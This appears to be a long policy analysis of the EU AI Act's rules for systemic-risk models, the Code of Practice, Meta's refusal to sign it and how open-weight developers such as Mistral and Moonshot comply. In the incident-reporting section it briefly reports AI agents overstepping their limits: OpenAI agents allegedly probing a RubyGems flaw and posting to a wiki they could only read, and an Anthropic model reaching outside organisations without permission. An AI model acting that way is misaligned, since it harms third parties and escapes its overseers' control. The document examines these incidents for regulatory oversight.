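Benifei's complaint can be accurate even though OpenAI notified the AI Office. OpenAI may have published its post first and notified the Office afterwards, which the Code allows if the notice arrives within the deadline. Or the Office may already have had the notice, which it must keep confidential, while members of the Parliament learned of the intrusion from the blog. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the intrusion but gives no date, so it is unclear which came first or whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline for a security breach. Because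 OpenAI did notify the Office, the stronger criticism, that the company bypassed the reporting system, is wrong. Benifei's concern about how much officials depend on companies to come forward remains reasonable.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, contrasts the EU with California, where officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. But it also finds that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

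### Incidents that fall short of the threshold

OpenAI did not formally report every incident. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. According to Euractiv, the researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report.

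Also in May, OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a dormant German-language wiki that they were only permitted to read. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) took this to be a report about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face.

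The wiki incident shows that the threshold is hard to apply. Hennis points out that nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, likewise finds that the incident fits neither of the Code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. But the agents got around the site's restrictions, so one could call the incident a security breach and dispute only whether it was serious. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty relatively narrowly.

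Under the Code, signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and include relevant data on them when they report a connected serious incident, but they do not have to report each near miss separately. GovAI recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and extending reporting regimes to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends more reliable ways of establishing which agent was involved in an incident, and clearer rules on the data developers must preserve. Better attribution would also help with open-weight models, but data-preservation rules would help less because the developer never had the data from copies that other people run.

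### The Commission's questions in November

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about that summer's incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In one incident, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

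In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The first two questions suggest that the companies' earlier reports and disclosures had not fully informed the Commission.

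In early December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Legal experts had questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

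### Open-weight incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic control access to the models involved in these incidents, so they can stop an agent, examine its logs and reconstruct what it did. Even so, it took outsiders to reveal the RubyGems incident. An open-weight provider would have to rely on outsiders far more often.

There is no clear public example of a provider reporting a serious incident with an open-weight model under Article 55. The Brussels Times names Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its models, among the companies that have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. It does not identify the model or say whether Alibaba reported anything to the AI Office.

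The lack of a public example is weak evidence that no such incidents have happened. A provider may have reported one in confidence. Victims may also never learn which model an attacker used, or that the attacker used one at all.

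## The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal to sign it

The Code of Practice contains most of the detail on Article 55's safety duties, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Meta, the best-known Western developer of open-weight models, refused to sign in July 2025.

### How independent experts drafted the Code

Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. A code had to cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. The code was due by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could set common rules itself, so companies that disliked the drafts had little to gain from letting the process fail.

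The AI Office began drawing up the Code of Practice on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities, civil society and rightsholders' groups. The participants worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation, and internal governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote the text, and participants commented on each draft. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. The model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and some civil society groups complained that this gave companies privileged access.

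The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. None of them gave systemic-risk models with public weights a track of their own, but several changes affected these models:

- The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that providers should consider but need not always assess. This helps open-weight developers in particular, because discrimination depends heavily on how other people use a model, which these developers cannot see.
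- The March draft's security commitment covered unreleased weights and required at least "SL3", a security level defined by the American research organisation RAND. The final text drops the RAND label but describes much the same attacker. It also contains the exemption for models weaker than one that anyone can download.
- The March draft had a separate commitment on independent external assessors, one of sixteen commitments on safety and security. The final chapter has ten, and the requirement for outside evaluators is now in an appendix.

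The chairs delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate, meaning it properly covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU, but the Commission did not do this, and the Code remained voluntary.

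### What a signature changes

The statutory duties are the same for every provider of a systemic-risk model. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following such a standard creates a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must assume that the provider complies unless they can show otherwise. The Code creates no such presumption, so the Commission could find a provider in breach of Article 55 even if it kept every commitment in the Code.

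Signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission supervises a company. According to its guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. It also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Signatories also belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which works on applying the Code consistently. Companies that have not signed have no seat on the taskforce when it discusses how to interpret unclear measures.

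A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. For example, if the Code asks for outside evaluators and the provider used its own staff, it might describe how independent they were of the development team and argue that their results are as reliable. The Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

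Signing does not prevent such requests. The AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, in autumn 2026. A signatory can answer partly by pointing to documents it has already sent, while a non-signatory may have to explain its whole method first.

### Meta's announcement

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", in a statement quoted by Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He objected that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan did not specify in the statement which measures he meant or which chapter they were in.

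The refusal was no surprise, since Meta had not joined the more than one hundred companies that signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the Act early, in September 2024. In February 2025, while the chairs were working on their third draft, Kaplan told an audience in Brussels that the Code would impose unworkable requirements and that Meta could not sign it as it stood.

In early July 2025, the heads of more than forty large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. Kaplan also said Meta shared their concern that regulatory overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". But the letter did not ask companies to reject the Code, and Mistral, which signed the letter, later signed the Code as well.

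The Commission had already refused the pause that the European companies wanted. After Kaplan's statement, a spokesman said that companies outside the Code would have to show in other ways that they comply, and might face closer scrutiny. The European companies later got part of what they wanted when the amending law of July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

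Most of Meta's competitors signed. Mistral and OpenAI announced their decisions within days of the Code's publication, and Anthropic followed on 21 July. On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would probably sign, and it did. Google agreed to sign on 30 July but complained that parts of the Act and the Code departed from EU copyright law, might expose trade secrets and could slow approvals. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The European Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI.

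Several signatories, including Mistral, Google, OpenAI and IBM, publish model weights, so a company can sign the Code and still have an open-weight business. Their example is only limited evidence against Meta's position, because most of the open models they had published by mid-2025 were probably below the systemic-risk threshold. Signing the safety chapter would have been a heavier burden for a company that planned to publish the weights of its most capable model.

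xAI's choice is awkward for Meta in another way. Meta could also have signed one chapter and rejected the others. It rejected all three, although the companies that explained their objections most clearly had complained mainly about copyright.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan named no measures, so the claim can only be tested against measures he likely meant. The table compares seven of these with the closest wording in the Act.

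| Code provision | What a signatory promises | Closest text in the Act | Does it add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, Measure 1.4 | Technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright | Art. 53(1)(c): a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Arguably, because the article requires a policy and does not mention output |
| Copyright, Measure 1.5 | A contact point and a complaints procedure for rightsholders | Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes, a small administrative duty |
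| Safety, Appendix 3.5 | Independent outside evaluators before release, with exceptions | Art. 55(1)(a): model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Yes |
| Safety, Measures 1.1 and 7.7 | A Framework and a Model Report, sent without a request | Art. 53(1)(a): technical documentation, on request | Yes, in procedure |
| Safety, Measure 4.2 | No release while the company finds the risk unacceptable | Art. 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks | Disputed |
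| Safety, Measure 8.1 | Defined responsibilities for systemic risk inside the company | No article; the preamble mentions accountability and governance processes | Yes, in detail |
| Safety, Commitment 9 | Reports of serious security breaches, and fixed deadlines | Art. 55(1)(c): report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Yes, for breaches that have not yet caused one of the harms in the Act |

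Meta's case against the Code is strongest on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but does not specify who must do it. The Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that lawmakers meant to leave providers a choice. A company could fairly complain that the Code reinstates the compulsory outside testing that lawmakers considered and dropped in 2023.

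Meta could make a similar argument about copyright. A policy to respect opt-outs concerns how a developer collects data, whereas Measure 1.4 concerns what the model later produces. The difference matters for open weights because a filter that blocks copied passages works only where someone runs it, although removing duplicates from the training data reduces verbatim copying in every copy of the model. The Code makes one allowance for developers that use a free and open-source licence, who need only warn users against infringing uses and do not have to prohibit them in the licence. Meta's Llama licence did not qualify because it was not open-source under the Act, but its acceptable-use policy could easily contain such a prohibition.

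The Code's other copyright measures add less to existing law than they seem to. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls or use known piracy sites when they collect text from the web, but the EU's exception for text and data mining already covers only works that the developer can lawfully access.

The drafters can answer most of these objections by citing Article 56. It required them to cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to describe measures and procedures for managing systemic risks. A code that merely repeated Article 55 would not have met that requirement. Article 55 also requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", and the drafters could reasonably regard independent testing as part of that standard for the most capable models. They allowed exceptions to independent testing, and the Code's preamble also allows signatories to argue that another method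 achieves the same safety at lower cost.

Meta is therefore right that several measures go beyond the wording of the two articles. Its claim that they go "far beyond the scope" of the Act is harder to defend, because all seven cover subjects that the Act assigned to the drafters. Only outside evaluation and the safeguards on output clearly remove a choice that the Act seems to leave to providers.

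Although the Code is voluntary, its extra requirements become a point of reference even for companies that do not sign, because the Commission invites them to measure themselves against it. This is probably the fairest version of Meta's complaint that the Code asks for too much. A non-signatory still has one advantage, because it can write in its gap analysis that the Act does not require outside evaluators, and the Commission would then have to base any fine on Article 55 itself.

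### Are there "legal uncertainties"?

Kaplan's other complaint has some support in the Commission's own publications. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared fifteen months after the Code and examines how signatories should interpret Commitment 8. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The study concentrates on this measure because it needs more clarification than the other two, which cover resources and risk culture.

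The study interprets the measure by considering its ordinary meaning, related law and its purpose, then applying general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. A company that signed the Code in August 2025 had to assign these responsibilities without this guidance.

The Code's vaguer provisions for open-weight developers do not settle how much fine-tuning a safeguard must survive, when an incident involving uncontrolled copies counts as resolved, or how to tell whether one model is weaker than another. These questions are easier to answer for a company that hosts its models, so Meta had more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to worry about committing to such standards.

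But refusing to sign removes few of these uncertainties. Article 55 still applies to Meta, and it is much vaguer than the Code. For instance, it requires "adequate" cybersecurity without describing the attackers a company must defend against. The Commission published its guidelines on the same day as Kaplan's statement, and the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found them helpful but warned that important questions remained. Those questions affect both signatories and non-signatories.

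Signing adds one uncertainty, because a company then has to consider whether it has kept its commitments under the Code as well as whether it has complied with the Act, and it could do one without the other. A company that doesn't sign has only the Act to consider, but has less guidance on how to comply.

### Meta's models since 2025

Meta published no systemic-risk model in the months after its refusal. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, and Meta kept the weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this as a turn away from Meta's open-weight strategy. Meta has since published the weights of some models and kept its most capable ones closed.

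| Model | Release | Weights | Against the 10^25 FLOP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Public | Above, at 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Public | Below, at about 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Unclear |
| Glimmer | August 2026 | Public, Apache 2.0 licence | Unclear, probably below |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at release | Unclear |
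| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Unclear |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Public, Muse Model License | Unclear, plausibly above |

The compute estimates for Llama 4 use Meta's figures. Meta reports that Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters, and that it trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion.

Muse Spark Open is the most important of the newer models here. It is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token, but does not disclose the training compute. A model of that size passes the compute threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens.

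A document Meta published for another purpose narrows the range. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the summary that Article 53 requires, covers Muse Spark and reports more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. Suppose that Muse Spark Open went through 30 trillion tokens once:

6 × (4.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is three quarters of the threshold, but "more than 10 trillion" is the highest range on the form, so the real total could be far larger. Reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data would also add to the total. But the summary gives the size of the datasets, and Meta may not have trained on all of the data. The summary also covers Muse Spark in general, and version 1.2 may have used a different mixture. The model is plausibly above the threshold, but these figures do not prove it.

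If Muse Spark Open is above the threshold, Meta had to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks before publishing it, whether or not Meta had signed the Code. Outsiders cannot check the calculation without the number of tokens. The policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this general problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. Uuk reports that the signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their compute use and test results.

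Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is based on Muse Spark. A model of that size trained from scratch would reach the threshold after about 56 trillion tokens. But Muse Spark's training compute would also count if Meta made Glimmer by cutting down Muse Spark's weights, rather than only training it on Muse Spark's outputs.

### Did the Act influence what Meta opened?

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) presents the release as a way to use the AI Act's exemptions. The article cites no evidence from Meta for this, and the legal argument is weak. The licence has "limited commercial terms" and allows many developers, but apparently not all, to use the model for free, so it would probably fail the Commission's test for open source. If the model is above the threshold, it would lose the exemption under any licence. Glimmer, which has an Apache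 licence, is a much better candidate for the exemption.

There is also no good evidence that the Act or the Code led Meta to keep its strongest models closed. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Article 55 applies to closed models too, but a hosted model may be easier to defend in a risk assessment, so the rules could have played some part. Commercial reasons would still be enough to explain the choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights but still planned to open version 1.2. This suggests a policy of publishing models after newer ones have overtaken them. In October, Meta introduced its "most capable models" in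 *Muse Wonder* (2026) three days before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

### What Meta publishes instead

Meta has its own safety policy, which it could use in a gap analysis. In April 2026 it replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". The new framework resembles the Code's procedure in several ways. Staff normally test a model before adding safeguards, then assign it one of three risk levels: "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". Meta may deploy a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower.

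Meta's framework is clearer than the Code in one respect on open release. Meta promises to update its published risk report when it moves a model "from a closed deployment to an open release". The Code requires an update when a provider learns that its earlier reasoning no longer holds, but does not mention a move to open release. Meta also promises a public report for each new frontier model it releases, open or closed. Signatories of the Code send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

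Three gaps would need explaining:

- The framework sets risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear risks.
- Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate", so it can decide to test a model without them. The Code makes outside evaluators the rule.
- Wang's office is responsible for both advanced AI and its risk assessment. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to that office, assign the risk level, and either can approve deployment. Meta also has an internal governance team and oversight by its board, so it probably covers the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 in some form. The question is whether the people who check the decision are independent enough of those who make it.

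When Meta launched Muse Spark Open, it wrote that it had evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a newer name for its policy, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be public. Meta published detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". A signatory would have had at most 15 business days to send the AI Office its Model Report.

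Fine-tuning can undo such safety training. On release day, PyTorch offered tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and for training it further with reinforcement learning. These tools have ordinary uses, and Meta encourages developers to customise the model. But whether the AI Office relies on the Code or on Article 55 alone, it would have good reason to ask how the safeguards perform after further training.

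The training summary for Muse Spark gives an early indication of how Meta complies without signing the Code. Meta answered "No" when asked whether it had signed, and then had to describe how it respects copyright opt-outs. It referred readers to its page for web developers, and stated elsewhere in the form that its crawlers are designed to respect standard web protocols. It also referred readers to that page when asked for the most relevant websites it had collected data from.

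The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed Meta's training-data summary in July 2026. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because important information was only available through links. The section on synthetic and other data scored zero for usefulness. Meta had written that "a collection of generative AI models" produced the synthetic data, without naming them. These are the researchers' grades, not a finding by the Commission, and the summary does not cover safety. Still, the grades suggest that Meta has given little public explanation of its alternative to the Code's copyright measures, though it may have told the AI Office more in confidence.

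*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI, a signatory, explained how its safety, security and transparency work corresponds to the Code in July 2026, shortly before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules.

### The code Meta agreed to sign

In the same month, Meta announced that it would sign a different code, also voluntary, that helps companies meet the Act's transparency duties for AI-generated material, such as the duty to label deepfakes. The European Commission introduced this code on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

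In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Markus Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice-president for public policy in Europe, gave the company's reasons for signing. He wrote that people increasingly need help to identify realistic AI-generated media, and that Meta had been working on labels for it since February 2024. He also warned against a growing array of labels that would overwhelm users and make regulation more complex for companies.

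The two decisions are compatible. As PPC Land points out, one code covers the obligations attached to models and the other covers the labelling of their output. Meta's willingness to sign the labelling code suggests that it has no objection in principle to codes under the AI Act. That code was also easier to sign, since Meta already labelled AI-generated content on its platforms and could present the code as a continuation of that work. Signing it does not help Meta show that it complies with Article 55.

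## Which open-weight developers the rules reach in practice

Meta refused to sign the Code, but it has much to lose from a dispute with the Commission because it has offices, staff and a very large number of users in the EU. Several developers that now publish stronger open-weight models than Meta's have far less at stake in the EU.

The table gives the position of nine other developers in early December 2026. "Unknown" marks points on which there is no clear public information.

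| Developer | Strongest open-weight model known | Licence | Training compute (FLOP) | Signed the Code | Public safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Custom; companies that sell hosted access need a separate licence | No published figure; probably above 10^25 | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | About 3 × 10^24, from reported chip-hours | Yes | Yes |
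| Google | Gemma 4 31B, 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Unknown, probably below 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Ergo, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Nemotron series; strongest current version unclear | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8, previewed July 2026; release of the weights unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
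| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Unknown; its predecessor K3 had a custom licence | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |

The signatures come from the European Commission's list as it stood in September 2026. No Chinese developer is on it.

OpenAI reports in its model card that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that is about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Google would have had to train Gemma 4 31B on some 54 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. For these two companies, the Code's safety chapter therefore matters mainly for the models they host. Of the four signatories, Mistral most clearly has to apply the chapter to weights it gives away. Amazon may have to as well, depending on how much compute it used for Ergo.

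The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safety frameworks from Google DeepMind and Amazon, and OpenAI and Nvidia have published their own. Zhipu had indicated by late 2025 that it was working on a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A safety framework is weak evidence of careful assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word.

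Mistral is French, so it needs no representative in the EU. It is unknown whether the other eight have appointed one. Under Article 54, a representative must show its written mandate to the AI Office on request, so a company could have a representative without announcing it.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), but published its estimate before Moonshot released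 the K3.1 Pro weights. The leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap with the best models in existence is larger than Raschka's figure.

The gap between open models and the frontier had already narrowed in July. *Kimi K3*, an Interconnects newsletter article, judged that K3 would make the gap the smallest it had been since DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. When Moonshot later announced K3.1 Pro, Willison reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' general index, three points below the closed Claude Opus 5.5.

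Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on the same index. The Chinese models that Cornelißen (2026) lists above it in *Mistral Large 4* include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 30. Mistral's model does better at programming, where it narrowly led the open models on two tests at the end of October. It scored 41% on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot was about to publish, scored 67%.

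These scores also affect classification. Moonshot's own benchmark results put K3.1 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the company would find it hard to argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

### Mistral

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run passed 10^25 FLOP if the chips averaged about a fifth of their peak speed, which developers usually exceed. Large 4 is therefore probably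 a systemic-risk model, though Mistral has not published a figure to confirm this.

Mistral's licence terms have become stricter. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Large 4 has a modified MIT licence that requires any company selling hosted access to models to have a separate agreement with Mistral, whatever the company's revenue. As with Kimi K3, that condition rules out the open-source exemption, so Mistral must provide the full set of documents for Large 4 even if the model turns out to be below the compute threshold.

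There is good evidence that Mistral tested Large 4 for one systemic risk before releasing its weights. During the preview, cybersecurity specialists, selected partners and "state authorities" looked for problems in real settings, using a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This resembles the Code's staged access and its requirement to test the version with the fewest safeguards. Mistral does not name the authorities. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so the AI Office may or may not have been among them.

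But Mistral continued reinforcement learning throughout the preview, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks. Testers on 7 October therefore had a noticeably weaker model than the one people could download on 29 October. The preview also lasted 17 business days, slightly less than the 20 that the Code describes as appropriate for most tests, though Mistral may have begun its own tests earlier.

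The results Mistral published with the weights are mostly about refusals. It reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on three standard tests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the danger of a model whose refusals anyone can train away, for the reasons OpenAI's researchers gave when they tested gpt-oss.

Mistral's own warning is more telling evidence. Cornelißen reports that the company had observed since the preview that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. So Mistral looked for the risk, found some, and released the weights anyway. The Code allows this if the provider judges the risk acceptable, but safeguards that arrive months after the weights seem to offer little support for that judgment.

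None of this evidence covers biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Mistral may have assessed these risks in its Model Report to the AI Office. It had yet to publish a detailed technical report when it released the weights.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine companies, behind the Chinese non-signatories Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and gave it a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and xAI. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its index relies on public data and on what companies choose to provide (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). A company that reported fully to the AI Office but told the public nothing would also do badly. The index appeared in July, before Large 4. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a signature as a sign of better safety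 practice.

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot also hosts its models before it publishes their weights. It announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, offered it through its website and API, and promised the weights by 27 July, as Willison noted. It did the same with K3.1 Pro in the autumn. A delay of about eleven days gives a developer some chance to notice problems, but Moonshot has not presented the delay as a safety measure.

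Moonshot mainly publishes information about how well its models perform. It released K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. These scores do not replace a risk assessment, and there is no public evidence that Moonshot carried one out before publishing the weights of K3 or K3.1 Pro, or that it notified the Commission of either model.

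Moonshot has paid some attention to safety. In a comparison by Mistral, a competitor with no reason to favor Moonshot, Kimi K3 refused 94% of harmful cyber requests, close to Large 4's rate and far above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 51%.

K3 is large enough that it quite likely passed the compute threshold. If it did, Moonshot had to assess the model's systemic risks before the July upload, even though it had not signed the Code. Mistral had the same duty in October. But the AI Office may have to ask Moonshot for the kinds of documents that Mistral has promised to send.

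Other Chinese companies have at least been associated with testing before release. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei, though not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu, contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report recommends evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and the option to roll back or shut down. It states that it does not represent any company's position, so it does not commit Alibaba to anything. It also recommends that responsibility follow each party's actual control over a model. Under that principle, a developer would be responsible for less after publishing its weights than it is under the AI Act.

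Chinese developers may have reasons not to sign European codes. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a republished legal commentary, discusses their absence from the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed. It suggests that a company which pursues the European market too openly could prompt Beijing to restrict the export of advanced model weights, while one that stays away faces case-by-case scrutiny in Europe. This is the commentator's inference, and no developer has confirmed it. Developers may simply see little to gain from taking on the obligations that signing brings.

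### European users and testers

European companies are adopting these models anyway. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into software for managing industrial products, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, according to Huxiu. In October, Politico reported that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral in favour of Chinese open models. These cases do not show how common the practice is. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies taking on such risks unwittingly, because software the companies regard as open-source may rely on Chinese models.

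Open-weight models attract European customers partly because of their cost and partly because nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Claude Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The government later withdrew the controls, but European customers had seen that they could suddenly lose access to a foreign supplier's model. Mistral uses the same argument to sell Large 4, and adds that closed models often refuse legitimate security work.

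Two EU bodies are now examining the Chinese models. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing a couple of them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has included Chinese models in a wider study alongside American and European ones. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access.

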